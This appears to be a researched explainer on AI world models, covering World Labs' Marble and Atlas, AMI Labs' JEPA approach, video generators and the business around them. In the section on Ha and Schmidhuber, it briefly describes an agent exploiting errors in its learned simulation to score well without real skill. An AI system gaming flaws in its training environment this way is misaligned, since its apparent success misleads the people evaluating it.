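# "World models" as AI's next frontier: World Labs, AMI Labs and the industry's claims

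## What "world model" means, and how the industry took it up in 2024 and 2025

A world model is an AI system that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to an action by a person or machine. Psychologists and roboticists have worked with versions of the idea for decades. In 2024 and 2025, well-known scientists, start-ups and large AI companies began to present world models as the successor to large language models (LLMs), the neural networks that learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text and drive chatbots such as ChatGPT.

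Two start-ups are central to the industry's work on world models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and one of the main creators of the ImageNet picture database, co-founded World Labs in 2024. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was chief AI scientist at Meta until late 2025, then started Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) in Paris. AMI raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). In a September 2026 post listed under its *Research & Insights*, World Labs announced that it was joining the chipmaker AMD.

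Companies have also used the phrase for video generators, tools for building 3D scenes, playable games that a neural network draws frame by frame, and robot controllers. Success with one of these is often weak evidence about the others, so the definition matters more here than it usually does in AI.

### State, action, next state

The strictest usage comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and collecting rewards. Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, gives it in a footnote: a world model takes the agent's current state and its action, and computes something from which one can predict the next state. In short:

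next state = f(current state, action)

For example, a hand pushes a cup near the edge of a table 75 centimetres high. The state is the cup's position, speed and tilt, and the action is the push. Once the cup is over the edge, school physics supplies f. For every hundredth of a second, f adds about 0.1 metres per second to the downward speed, then lowers the cup by the distance it covers at that speed. After roughly 39 rounds, the cup hits the floor at about 3.8 metres per second. The result depends on the action, so with no push the cup stays where it is. A learned world model gets its f from examples instead of from Newton's laws. Where the outcome is uncertain, such as whether the cup breaks, it can give a probability for each possible next state.

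An LLM computes something else:

next token = g(all the tokens so far)

A token is a word or a piece of one. Nothing in this formula stands for the cup or the push. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese survey of the field, opens with nearly the same example, a glass knocked off a table. In its telling, a chatbot asked what happens will explain potential energy, elastic deformation and stress waves, while a five-year-old will say that the glass broke. Researchers disagree about whether an LLM nevertheless forms some inner equivalent of f. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks it does, whereas Mitchell knows of little evidence that LLMs capture anything like a detailed causal simulation.

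Mitchell also cites a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, who ranks models by the questions people can answer with them. A look-up table holds fixed answers to fixed questions. A map shows where things are. An orrery, a clockwork model of the planets, shows how they move. With a simulator, people can also answer counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if the table were twice as high or the cup were made of steel. Much of what companies said in 2024 and 2025 amounts to claiming that their models are simulators, but their evidence supports only lower levels of the scale.

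### From Craik to LeCun

AI researchers usually trace the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind carries a small-scale model of outside reality and of its own possible actions. A creature with such a model can try out actions in its head and reject those that would kill it. Researchers applied the idea to neural networks in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

Many of today's projects go back to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, as Fortune (2026) noted in May. Their agent had three parts. One network compressed each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers, called a latent representation. A second network predicted the next list from the current one and the action. This second network is f, with the compressed frame in place of the true state. A small controller chose the actions. In a version of the shooter Doom where the player dodges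 fireballs, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the network's predictions, which they called a hallucinated dream, and it then worked in the real game. In some dreams, however, the controller exploited errors in the predictions by moving in a way that kept the monsters from ever firing, which did not work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber removed much of this advantage by making the dream more random. Agents trained in learned worlds still exploit the places where those worlds are wrong.

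LeCun's position paper of June 2022, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, made the world model one module of a larger agent. *From language models to world models* (Chatellier, 2026), written for the French data protection authority, describes this module as filling in what the senses miss about the present and predicting plausible futures, including those that would follow from actions another module proposes. It works in an abstract representation, so it can ignore details such as the leaves moving on a tree. Extra variables let it represent several possible futures at once, which is necessary for predicting the path of a bouncing rugby ball. For the cup, such a model would predict "on the floor, in pieces" but not where each shard lands. AMI Labs is pursuing LeCun's design for the world model, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

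In all of this work, the world model is part of an agent, which consults it before acting. Quanta Magazine compared it to a snow globe that the AI carries around. The systems that companies began to show the public in 2024 mostly produced things for people to look at.

### Renderers, simulators and planners

In June 2026, Li tried to organize the terminology in an essay for World Labs. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) starts from the loop in reinforcement learning textbooks. An agent acts, the action changes the state of the world, and the agent receives an observation, such as light on a retina or pixels in a frame, but never sees the state itself. The difference between state and observation explains a familiar fault of AI video. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* describes a video of a dog whose collar disappears when it runs behind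 a love seat, which then turns into a sofa. The generator was predicting plausible images and kept no record of the collar.

Li sorts world models by which piece of the loop they put out. Set beside a language model, and applied to the cup, her three kinds look like this:

| System | Output | The cup pushed off the table |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Text | "The cup falls and probably breaks" |
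| Renderer | Observations (pixels) | A video of a cup tipping, falling and shattering, convincing to the eye but not necessarily right |
| Simulator | State | The cup's position, speed and shape at each instant, and then those of the pieces |
| Planner | Actions | Commands to a robot arm: reach left, close the fingers before the cup goes over |

In Li's account, renderers are the most mature commercially, but nobody should trust one to design a building or train a robot. Planners are the least mature. Almost all the impressive robot videos of the past two years come from constrained laboratory set-ups, with few objects and short tasks. Li calls the simulator the most consequential of the three, because one could derive both the picture and the consequences of an action from it. But training data for simulators is scarce, and a generated scene can look perfect while its surfaces pass through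 one another or its scale is off, which makes the physics wrong.

Li ranks simulation highest, and her essay presents Marble, World Labs' commercial generator of 3D scenes, as a first move into it. The essay also cites Nvidia's estimate that the market for Nvidia's own simulation platform exceeds a trillion dollars. Li's scheme is still useful for telling products apart, and this section uses it below, but it is looser than the formula. A planner takes an observation and a goal and returns an action, and it doesn't have to predict anything to do so. Li counts vision-language-action models as attempts at planners, and many of these turn camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands. Marble is also an awkward fit, because it would supply the shapes of the cup and the table but a separate physics engine would have to calculate the fall. Chatellier describes Marble's scenes as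 static and non-interactive.

Li argues that the kinds are merging because the same knowledge of geometry and physics underlies all of them. In principle, a model that can draw the cup from any side should also be able to predict what a push would do to it and guide a hand towards it. As evidence, she cites a few robotics projects that build on a trained video generator to predict the world and actions together. This evidence makes the idea a reasonable research bet, though most of the work remains to be done.

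### The claims of 2024 and 2025

OpenAI made the first big claim of the period on February 15, 2024, when it presented Sora, a model that produced up to a minute of video from a text prompt. According to the technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), a network compresses video into a latent representation and cuts it into small blocks of space and time, and Sora learns to recover clean blocks from noisy ones. Larger training runs gave visibly better video, and OpenAI concluded that scaling was "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". It cited videos in which people stayed the same after passing out of view ("often, though not always"), a painter's brushstrokes remained on the canvas, and a burger kept its bite marks.

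OpenAI concedes in the same report that Sora gets many basic interactions wrong, such as glass shattering. Sora also rendered video without taking actions as input. The user wrote a prompt and received a finished clip. Even in OpenAI's Minecraft demonstration, Sora controlled the player while it rendered the game. Chatellier, writing two years later, excludes Sora and Google's Veo from the class of world models for this reason, since a viewer cannot try a different action and see what follows. OpenAI hedged in the text of the report by calling scaling a path to simulators, but the title made a stronger claim.

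Google DeepMind gave actions a larger role. *Genie* (2024), posted eight days after the Sora report, described its 11-billion-parameter model as a "foundation world model". Genie was trained on unlabelled internet videos, which don't record button presses, so part of the network had to infer the controls from the changes between frames. A user could then steer through the generated world frame by frame.

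World Labs started that spring and raised $230 million within months. *Should AI Learn to Dream to Achieve AGI?* quotes the company's stated aim of building models that "perceive, generate, reason, and interact with the 3D world". Its first commercial product, Marble, came out in November 2025, and a successor, Atlas, followed in the autumn of 2026.

In late 2024, the start-ups Decart and Etched released Oasis, a playable copy of Minecraft in which a network generated each frame from the one before. Willison (2024), in *Genie 2*, noticed that a player who looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground would look back to find a new world. Oasis is an especially clear example of a renderer without a state, because it had nothing from which to rebuild a landscape that had left the screen.

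DeepMind's Genie 2, announced on December 4, 2024, partly fixed this. *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball et al., 2024) defines a world model as something that can simulate a virtual world, "including the consequences of taking any action". The system compresses each frame, predicts the next compressed frame from the earlier ones and a keyboard or mouse action, and turns the result back into a picture. It could generate different futures from the same starting image, depending on the action chosen, and could redraw things that had been out of sight. Most examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds, and the limit was a minute. In one of the outtakes, a ghost appears in a garden while the player does nothing.

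Genie 2 was a renderer in Li's scheme because it output pixels, but it also took actions as input, which brought it much closer to the formula than Sora. DeepMind also wanted to use it as a simulator. Its researchers placed SIMA, an agent that follows everyday-language instructions in video games, in a generated scene and told it to open a red door or a blue one. They called Genie 2 the path to training embodied agents safely and with the breadth that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need. Li's warning about robots and renderers applies to that plan, as does the earlier example of the monsters that never fired.

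Nvidia followed in January 2025 with Cosmos, a set of what it called world foundation models. Cosmos generates artificial scenes, with varying weather, light and geography, for training robots and self-driving cars. It too is a renderer used as a simulator. Chatellier groups it with GAIA-2, from the driving company Wayve, and finds such models excellent at specific tasks in constrained settings but not general. Nvidia has continued to develop Cosmos, and by May 2026 it had a research group called Cosmos Lab.

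DeepMind used its strongest wording about world models when it released Genie 3 in August 2025. In a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Genie 3 Is Here*, Jack Parker-Holder and Shlomi Fruchter called them "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI" because agents could train in an endless supply of simulated places. A user can explore a Genie 3 landscape for several minutes and make it rain. A year later, 蒋 still found its uses very limited and described it as essentially a video game simulator. Li classifies it as a renderer.

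Another DeepMind system fits the older meaning better but attracted less notice. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learns a model of Minecraft from recorded play and then practises inside that model. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the game purely from recorded data, a task that takes thousands of actions in a landscape the game generates anew each time. Danijar Hafner, comparing it with Genie 3, describes Dreamer 4 as an agent with a world model inside it. Minecraft is very different from a real kitchen, but Dreamer 4 at least uses its predictions for the purpose Craik had in mind, which was to try out actions before taking them.

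Smaller companies arrived throughout 2025. Louis Castricato left a doctorate on language models at Brown University to found Overworld, which makes game scenes that adapt as a character moves through them. Its model is therefore another renderer that takes actions as input. Castricato told the Associated Press, in a story Fortune published as *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026), that no other world model lets you simply walk through doors. DeepMind had shown an agent opening doors in Genie 2 about eighteen months earlier, although only its own researchers could try the model.

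### What the phrase was worth

Nearly everyone who promoted world models had a financial interest in them. The label distinguished the start-ups' work from chatbots, a market where OpenAI and Anthropic were far ahead. In *World Models and the Sparks of Little Robotics*, an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backs World Labs, Bowman-Davis (2024) admitted that the recent demonstrations had caused "significant confusion" but presented them as a key part of the future of robotics. Steve Jang of Kindred Ventures told the Associated Press that the future would hold many kinds of model. His firm has invested in Overworld, in a company that builds models for weather prediction, and in Extropic, which designs chips suited to world models.

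Chip companies are involved throughout the world-model industry. Nvidia gives developers Cosmos and sells the processors that run it. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia and Samsung both invested in AMI Labs. Etched, which helped make Oasis, designs chips, and AMD now owns World Labs. A model that generates a new view whenever a user moves needs a lot of computing power, so companies that sell computing stand to gain if such models catch on. Few of the people making the technical claims were therefore disinterested, though that doesn't make the claims false.

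Some of the people promoting world models also have doubts about the term. Li calls it "one of the most important and most overloaded terms in AI today". LeCun said on a podcast in 2026 that it was "quickly becoming a buzzword". He defined a world model as something that lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions, which would exclude much of what is called a world model. Alex LeBrun, AMI's chief executive, reportedly predicted in March 2026 that companies would adopt the label to raise money, the same month AMI announced that it had raised a billion dollars.

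Mitchell, who has no competing product, raises a more basic objection. In the article that 蒋 summarises, she says the term has come to stand for whatever current AI systems lack. She thinks compressed models that an AI can run forward would bring real improvements, but she worries that the industry will use the phrase to cover every gap between today's AI and AGI, including some that better physical prediction would not close, such as a system's poor sense of what it does and doesn't know. Press coverage offers examples of this broad use. Built In's *Move Over LLMs, World Models Are the Next Big Thing in AI* presents AGI as the ultimate prize, arguing that world models teach a machine how the physical world works and that it could then apply this knowledge to any problem. When the Goldman Sachs Global Institute published a report on world models in April 2026, Fortune (2026) introduced it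 by saying that the most powerful AI was still missing something fundamental, and that Goldman had a name for it.

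## World Labs: spatial intelligence and generated 3D worlds

World Labs uses "world model" for systems that support what Fei-Fei Li calls spatial intelligence, the ability to perceive, generate, reason about and act in three-dimensional space. Li founded the company in early 2024 with Justin Johnson, Ben Mildenhall and Christoph Lassner, who came from computer vision, graphics and machine learning. She made the case for spatial intelligence in *From Words to Worlds*, an essay published on November 10, 2025, two days before World Labs opened Marble to the public.

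### Why Li thinks language is not enough

Li sides with the scientists who think the loop of perception and action drove the growth of intelligence, since animals were sensing and moving long before any of them spoke. People still depend on this loop when they park a car or catch a bunch of keys, and children spend months learning how objects behave before they can name one. Li calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark" because they lack this experience.

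Li also argues that abstract thought relies on spatial thought. She cites Eratosthenes, who estimated the size of the Earth from a shadow in Alexandria when the sun cast none in Syene, and Watson and Crick, who found the structure of DNA by moving pieces of metal and wire around. She says that text alone cannot capture such work, but Eratosthenes only partly supports her claim. The angle he measured, about 7 degrees, is roughly a fiftieth of a circle, so the Earth's circumference is about fifty times the distance between the two cities. That calculation is easy to write down, but seeing that a shadow could give the angle took spatial insight.

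Li gives more direct evidence about current AI. She reports that the best models that handle both text and images rarely beat chance when estimating distance, orientation or size, and cannot find their way through mazes. She also says that generated videos often lose coherence within seconds. These claims describe the models of 2025 and will become outdated sooner than the rest of the essay.

She blames part of the trouble on the way most such models split their input into one- or two-dimensional sequences. This makes some simple tasks needlessly hard, such as counting the different chairs in a short video. If the camera passes the same chair twice, the chair appears at two places in the sequence, and the model has to recognize that it is one object. A model that stored objects by their location in the room would have much less trouble. World Labs has built its systems around this argument,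 which doesn't depend on how animals evolved.

Li says a world model must be generative, multimodal and interactive. It must generate worlds that stay consistent in appearance, geometry and physics, and whose present state follows from their past. For many uses, she also wants an explicit state that people or software can read, in addition to the network's latent representation. The model must accept any mix of pictures, video, depth measurements, text, gestures and actions. Given an action, it must return the next state of the world. Only this third requirement matches the reinforcement learning definition, and World Labs' products have been slowest to meet it.

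Li concedes that nobody has found a training task for world models as simple as predicting the next token. The internet holds a vast amount of video, but it is two-dimensional, so a model has to infer the third dimension. She calls Marble "only our first step" and expects creative tools to arrive first, useful robots later and scientific applications last.

### Marble: a scene made of blobs

According to World Labs, Marble turns text, images, video or a rough 3D layout into a persistent scene. It generates and stores the scene before anyone looks around, so, unlike in Oasis, a visitor who turns away from a bookcase and back will find the same bookcase.

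The storage format is 3D Gaussian splatting, which Bernhard Kerbl and colleagues, most of them at the French research institute Inria, introduced in 2023. A splatted scene is a long list of coloured, semi-transparent blobs with soft edges, often millions of them. For each blob the list gives a position, a width in three directions, a tilt, a colour and an opacity. To draw a view, a computer projects the blobs onto the screen, sorts them by distance and blends them from front to back. The colour of one pixel is

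colour = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂(1 − a₁) + c₃a₃(1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) + …

where c is a blob's colour and a is its opacity at that pixel. Suppose a red blob on the rim of a cup has an opacity of 0.6, and a white blob on the wall behind it has an opacity of 0.9. Red then makes up 60% of the pixel and white makes up 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. Whatever lies further back supplies the last 4%. An ordinary graphics chip can repeat this sum for a whole screen many times a second, so people can explore a finished scene in a web browser. In April 2026 World Labs described a system for streaming large splatted worlds over the web at varying levels of detail.

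Engineers normally use splatting to reconstruct real places from many overlapping photographs. The software starts with rough blobs, draws them from the position where each photograph was taken, compares the result with the photograph, and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference. Marble can start from a single picture or a sentence, so its network has to generate everything the input leaves out, including the backs of the furniture.

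Users can export the result as splats, video or a mesh, which is a surface of small triangles that game software can handle. Since January 2026, developers have also been able to call Marble from their own programs. The main limit comes from the splat format, which gives the blobs no weight or stiffness and doesn't record which ones belong to the cup and which to the table. A mesh lets a physics engine calculate when two surfaces collide, but someone still has to separate the cup from the table and specify the cup's weight.

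### RTFM and Atlas: pictures tied to places

A month before Marble, World Labs previewed RTFM, the Real-Time Frame Model, which generates video as the user moves instead of building a 3D scene. It starts from one or more pictures of a place. When the user steps forward or turns, the software calculates the new camera position, and the network generates what a camera there would see. RTFM stores each frame with its position and viewing direction, so it can generate the next frame using only the stored frames from nearby, however old they are. Li calls this a form of spatial memory. It keeps the world persistent without requiring the network to process the whole history at every step. RTFM could run on a single Nvidia H100 processor.

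RTFM learns to render reflections and shadows from patterns in its training video, so nobody has to program them. The drawback is that it produces only frames, so users can't export a scene. They also can't do anything in the world except move through it.

Atlas combines the two approaches. World Labs introduced it on September 1, 2026, and released it with developer tools on November 12. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes it as a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer", trained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data. A transformer, the design also used in chatbots, is a network in which each piece of the input can draw on every other piece. Diffusion makes pictures by starting from random noise and removing it bit by bit. "Autoregressive" means the system produces its output in sequence, feeding each result back in before making the next.

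To use Atlas, a person supplies some images and a path for the camera. Atlas encodes the images into what World Labs calls a spatial context, in which every image has a position in 3D space. For the first point on the path it starts from noise and removes it step by step, drawing on the context, until the noise has become a picture that fits the rest. It then continues along the path:

next view = h(earlier views and their camera positions, new camera position)

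Because position is part of the input, a user can place two unrelated photographs some distance apart, and Atlas generates a doorway or hallway to join them. It can produce up to a minute of 1440p video and can also output explicit 3D.

In World Labs' best illustration of the system, Atlas generated an aerial view of a whole property from one ground-level photograph of its garden. The garden was accurate, but Atlas had invented everything around it. When World Labs added a photograph of the cottage next to the garden, the cottage was accurate too, but the house to the left was still invented. With a third photograph, of the main house, the entire scene matched the real place. In a larger demonstration, Atlas generated flights high above Stanford's main quadrangle from two to twenty-five ground-level photographs.

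The same model therefore invents or reconstructs depending on how much input it has. That suits a film-maker well, but a surveyor would have to be more careful, because the invented house in the first version was meant to look as plausible as the real garden, and a viewer who hadn't seen the photographs would have no obvious way to tell which was real.

World Labs says that two or three images are typically enough for a faithful reconstruction, and it says in its own launch post that Atlas beats the best models trained only for 3D reconstruction. Researchers usually test reconstruction by holding back some photographs of a place, having the model generate views from the same camera positions, and measuring how closely the pictures match. A high score means that the model has the shapes and colours right, but the test doesn't measure whether it can predict what would happen if somebody pushed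 an object.

The formula for Atlas has the same limit. It resembles the formula for a world model, with the camera's new position in place of the action, but moving a camera changes nothing in the room. Atlas has to predict how the far side of the cup looks, which is difficult but different from predicting where the cup will land. Atlas can also work from video, in which things do move. World Labs classifies this as "space-time simulation" and lists its uses as reframing existing footage and preparing scenes for robot simulators.

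### Looking right and behaving right

Researchers have tested whether models that make good pictures also get the physics right, mostly using video generators. Saman Motamed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published the Physics-IQ benchmark in January 2025. It uses 66 real scenes involving solids, fluids, light, heat and magnetism. The team filmed each scene twice from three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos. A model receives the first three seconds, or a single frame if it can't take video, and generates the next five. The score depends on whether movement happens in the right places, at the right times and in the right amount. A score of 100 represents the agreement between two real takes of the same event, which differ slightly.

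The best model, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5, and OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, at 10. Sora's videos were nevertheless the most convincing. When the team showed a Gemini model pairs of videos and asked it to pick the generated one, it identified Sora's only about 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The scoring is somewhat harsh, since a model loses marks for an outcome that was possible but didn't occur. This could lower all the scores, but it doesn't easily explain why the most convincing model scored lowest.

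Scores rose within months. The Chinese start-up Sand AI reported a score of 56 for its model MAGI-1 when the model was given the opening seconds of a video. Given only a single frame, it scored about 30. Much of the improvement therefore depended on giving the model footage of motion already under way, which it only had to continue.

An experiment by Bingyi Kang and colleagues at ByteDance, published in November 2024, suggests why such models go wrong. The group trained video generators on simple simulated scenes of balls that moved, collided and fell, so it knew exactly what the correct answer was. The predictions were almost perfect for speeds and sizes like those in training. They failed outside that range, and larger models with more data did not fix the problem. The generators seemed to copy the most similar training example, and they matched colour first, then size, then speed, and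 shape last. They did better with new combinations of familiar objects. When the group raised the number of combinations in training from 6 to 60, the share of physically wrong videos fell from 67% to 10%. A company with enough varied video could therefore build a model that works in many situations without learning a general law, but the model would make errors in situations that the video didn't cover.

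Neither study tested Marble or Atlas, and both used generators that are now old, so their scores don't measure today's gap. But they do show that a convincing picture is poor evidence of correct physics. World Labs' founders have acknowledged a gap in physics. In December 2025, their investor Andreessen Horowitz published *What Comes After ChatGPT?*, a conversation with Li and Johnson. According to its summary, physics is what current world models are missing.

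World Labs has turned to robot simulation. On July 21, 2026, it announced that it had bought SceniX, a start-up co-founded by Yunzhu Li of Columbia University. A week later it published a post on what it calls real-to-sim-to-real, a way of training and evaluating robots. In the usual form of this method, engineers photograph a space such as a kitchen and turn the pictures into a 3D copy. They divide the copy into separate objects and give each one a weight, stiffness and friction. A robot controller then practises in the copy thousands of times, while a physics engine calculates the effect of every push. Finally, the engineers test the controller on a real robot in the original kitchen.

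Simulated worlds are attractive for robotics because they can supply training data. Fei-Fei Li points out that robotics has no equivalent of the internet's supply of text, and a simulated kitchen can produce practice runs day and night. In *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (2026), another Andreessen Horowitz conversation, she and Yunzhu Li discuss why robots may need a fundamentally different kind of training from language models.

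This division of labour lets World Labs use its strongest technology, reconstruction, and leave the cup's fall to equations that engineers already trust. A robot trained this way could therefore succeed even if the generative model hasn't learned any physics. But a photograph doesn't show whether a cup is full or how slippery the table is, so roboticists commonly train across many copies of a scene with different weights and frictions, much as Ha and Schmidhuber made their agent's dream more random. Invented structures, like the house in the garden example, are a practical hazard here because a robot could learn to steer around a wall that doesn't exist. More photographs reduce that risk, and Atlas can accept more than a hundred.

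### From start-up to part of AMD

World Labs had raised $230 million by September 2024 in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz, New Enterprise Associates and Radical Ventures. The chipmakers AMD, Intel and Nvidia also invested through their investment arms, according to The Decoder's *Startup founded by 'godmother of AI'*. On February 18, 2026, World Labs (2026) announced another $1 billion from investors including AMD, Nvidia and the design software company Autodesk.

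On September 28, 2026, AMD agreed to buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion in shares, between six and seven times what those two rounds had raised. It was AMD's second-largest acquisition, according to Lilly (2026) in *AMD To Buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs For $8.2B*. AMD announced the completion on November 16, but its filing with the US securities regulator dates the closing to November 13, the day after World Labs released Atlas. Kwon (2026), in *AMD, '월드랩스' 인수 완료…페이페이 리 앞세워 '피지컬 AI' 공략*, a Korean report that cites the filing, adds that AMD issued 14,978,322 shares to World Labs' shareholders. If Nvidia still held its stake in World Labs, it received shares in AMD, its main rival.

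Li said the reason for the sale was hardware. "Without having a focused hardware effort, AI is hobbled in efficiency," she wrote on X, as quoted in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026). She added that it also lacks scale and, for World Labs' purposes, stays "trapped in the digital world". World Labs (2026) gave similar reasons, saying it needed to scale up its work, reach more people and get closer to the hardware. AMD and World Labs had worked together since 2025 on training and running World Labs' models on AMD's chips. Li also described AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, as a great friend and an early investor. Li became AMD's chief scientist, reporting to Su, and Johnson and Mildenhall stayed on to lead the team with her.

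These reasons are plausible. Generating a minute of high-resolution video takes a great deal of computing, and World Labs says that Atlas improves as training compute grows, so the company had good reason to join one that makes processors. Less flatteringly, the same facts could also mean that $1.23 billion was not enough to compete independently with Google and Nvidia. It is unclear from Li's public statements how much that mattered.

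AMD plans to have World Labs' researchers work with its engineers on chips, software and complete systems while they continue their research on models, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026). Chips take years to design, so it helps to know early what the next kind of model will require. AMD also has to catch up with Nvidia, which already offers its own world models and simulation tools. Singal (2026) judged that the acquisition would narrow Nvidia's lead "a little" in *AMD agrees to buy World Labs to fill out its AI stack*.

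The purchase is decent evidence that the team is good. AMD had invested twice and spent a year running World Labs' models on its own processors, so it knew more about the technology than most outsiders. The price is weaker evidence that the models work as Li hopes. AMD gains if world models become popular, even if they get the physics wrong, and it can profit from the researchers' advice on chip design even if Marble never sells well. AMD also paid in shares, not cash, and its stock barely moved in after-hours trading on the day of the announcement. Sales of Marble and Atlas to studios, architects and robot makers would be a better test, but a company of AMD's size may never report them separately.

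## AMI Labs: LeCun's departure from Meta and the attempt to predict without pixels

AMI Labs wants to predict what will happen in a world without generating images of it, while World Labs builds worlds for people to look at. LeCun worked on this idea at Meta for years before he left to build a company around it.

### From Meta to AMI

The Financial Times reported on November 11, 2025 that LeCun planned to leave Meta, and he confirmed it eight days later. He had founded the company's research laboratory, FAIR, in 2013. Earlier in 2025, former employees had told Fortune that FAIR was "dying a slow death" while Meta favoured teams closer to its products, and in October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division. Fortune (2025) attributed the planned move to a fundamental disagreement about how to reach AGI. LeCun considers LLMs a dead end, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).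 He had also said that world models might take about a decade to mature, while Meta was racing to release products.

LeCun gives a friendlier account of his departure. In a WIRED interview, reposted as *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI*, he recalled telling Mark Zuckerberg in November that he could do the work "faster, cheaper, and better outside of Meta", where other companies would share the cost. LeCun said that Zuckerberg had always supported the research and that he agreed to work together. Meta did not invest in AMI, but LeCun was discussing a collaboration in which AMI's models might power the assistants in Meta's smart glasses. Sharing the cost makes sense for technology aimed at factories and hospitals, where Meta does little business.

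LeCun is AMI's executive chairman and still a professor at New York University (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). LeBrun, the chief executive, previously co-founded Nabla, a French company whose software writes doctors' notes from their conversations with patients. The founding team also includes Mike Rabbat, who worked with LeCun on earlier JEPA models, and Saining Xie, who co-invented the diffusion transformer, the type of network that Sora uses and that AMI argues against.

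Within a month of confirming his departure, LeCun was discussing a valuation of roughly $3.5 billion with investors (Smith, 2025). AMI closed its $1.03 billion round in March 2026, when it was less than three months old. Bloomberg notes that the $3.5 billion excludes the new money, so AMI was valued at about $4.5 billion after the round, and the new investors received roughly 23% of the company. They included Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office, and they were paying for the team and its research plan, since AMI had no product to sell.

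### How JEPA learns, and how it can fail

A JEPA model has two networks, an encoder and a predictor. Suppose a camera films a robot hand pushing a cup. The encoder compresses the current frame into a latent representation, z. The predictor takes z and the push, a, and predicts the representation of the next frame. Then the encoder compresses the frame that the camera actually recorded next, and the training program compares the two:

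prediction error = (predicted z′ − actual z′)²

The program adds up this error over all the numbers in the representation and adjusts both networks to reduce it. Neither network has to generate an image of the cup. The encoder can also lower the error by leaving out details the predictor cannot predict, such as the flicker of a lamp, which is the main attraction of the design.

The same freedom causes its main failure. The easiest way to make the future predictable is to leave out everything. If the encoder turns every frame into the number 5, the predictor can always answer 5, and the error is (5 − 5)² = 0. That is a perfect score from a model that can't tell a cup on the table from a cup on the floor. Researchers call this collapse, and they prevent it with a second term, the regulariser:

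loss = prediction error + λ × regulariser

The number λ sets the weight of the second term. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses a regulariser that pushes the representations of different frames to spread out in a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) in every direction. This is hard to test directly in 192 dimensions, so the program projects the points onto 1,024 random lines and tests whether they form a bell curve on each one. A collapsed encoder maps every frame to the same point, so it fails the test on every line and receives a large penalty.

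Earlier JEPA models avoided collapse in more complicated ways. Some compared the prediction with the output of a second, slowly changing copy of the encoder, which works for reasons researchers only partly understand. Others froze an encoder already trained on photographs. The earlier method closest to LeWorldModel had seven loss terms and six settings to tune. LeWorldModel has one setting to tune, λ, which Maes and colleagues set to 0.1.

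### Planning with the model

Once trained, the model can compare plans before a robot carries one out. In a toy version, z is a single number, the cup's position along the table, and the predictor has learned the rule z′ = z + a. The cup starts at 0 and should end at 3. Each action is −1, 0 or +1, which gives 27 possible plans of three steps. The planner runs each one through the rule and scores the final position by its squared distance from the goal. Five of them look like this:

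| Actions | Predicted positions | Score (z − 3)² |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
| +1, +1, 0 | 1, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 0, +1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 4 |
| +1, −1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 9 |
| −1, −1, −1 | −1, −2, −3 | 36 |

The first plan has the lowest score of all 27, so the robot pushes right three times. In a real system, the goal is usually a photograph of the finished task, which the encoder turns into a target representation. There are also too many possible plans to try them all, so LeWorldModel's planner samples some at random, keeps the best, samples new ones that resemble them, and repeats.

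Errors grow with each predicted step. If a real push moves the cup only 0.9 units, the plan above leaves the cup at 2.7. The robot therefore carries out only the first few actions, looks again and makes a new plan.

### The argument about pixels

AMI Labs concedes on its website that generative models, which predict the data itself, have been astonishingly successful with language. But it objects that much of what a camera or other sensor records is unpredictable, so a video generator has to predict where every shard of a broken cup lands. Older video predictors also produced blurry images. If a cup might roll left or right, the single picture with the smallest average error shows a faint cup on each side.

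Diffusion models have weakened the second complaint, because they can pick one of the possible futures and draw it sharply. JEPA doesn't fully escape the problem either, because a predictor that gives only one answer will tend towards an average of the possible representations. LeCun's 2022 design had extra variables to allow for a range of futures, but the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) finds that one recent attempt to do this with JEPA has so far worked only in theory and in toy experiments.

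Speed is the stronger argument for JEPA. According to the same survey, Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC takes about 16 seconds to plan one action, while generating pixels to plan takes about four minutes under comparable conditions. Even 16 seconds is far too slow to catch a falling cup that reaches the floor in 0.4 seconds.

Generated pictures still have a practical advantage because people can inspect them and companies can sell them. A film studio can buy a scene from Marble, but it has no use for a latent representation made up of 192 numbers. An engineer watching a generated video may also notice that the robot's hand has passed through the table, but the same mistake is hard to see in a latent representation. Maes and colleagues partly got round this by training a separate network to turn LeWorldModel's representations back into pictures. The pictures showed the general layout of a scene but lost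 finer details, such as the angle of the robot's gripper.

### V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel

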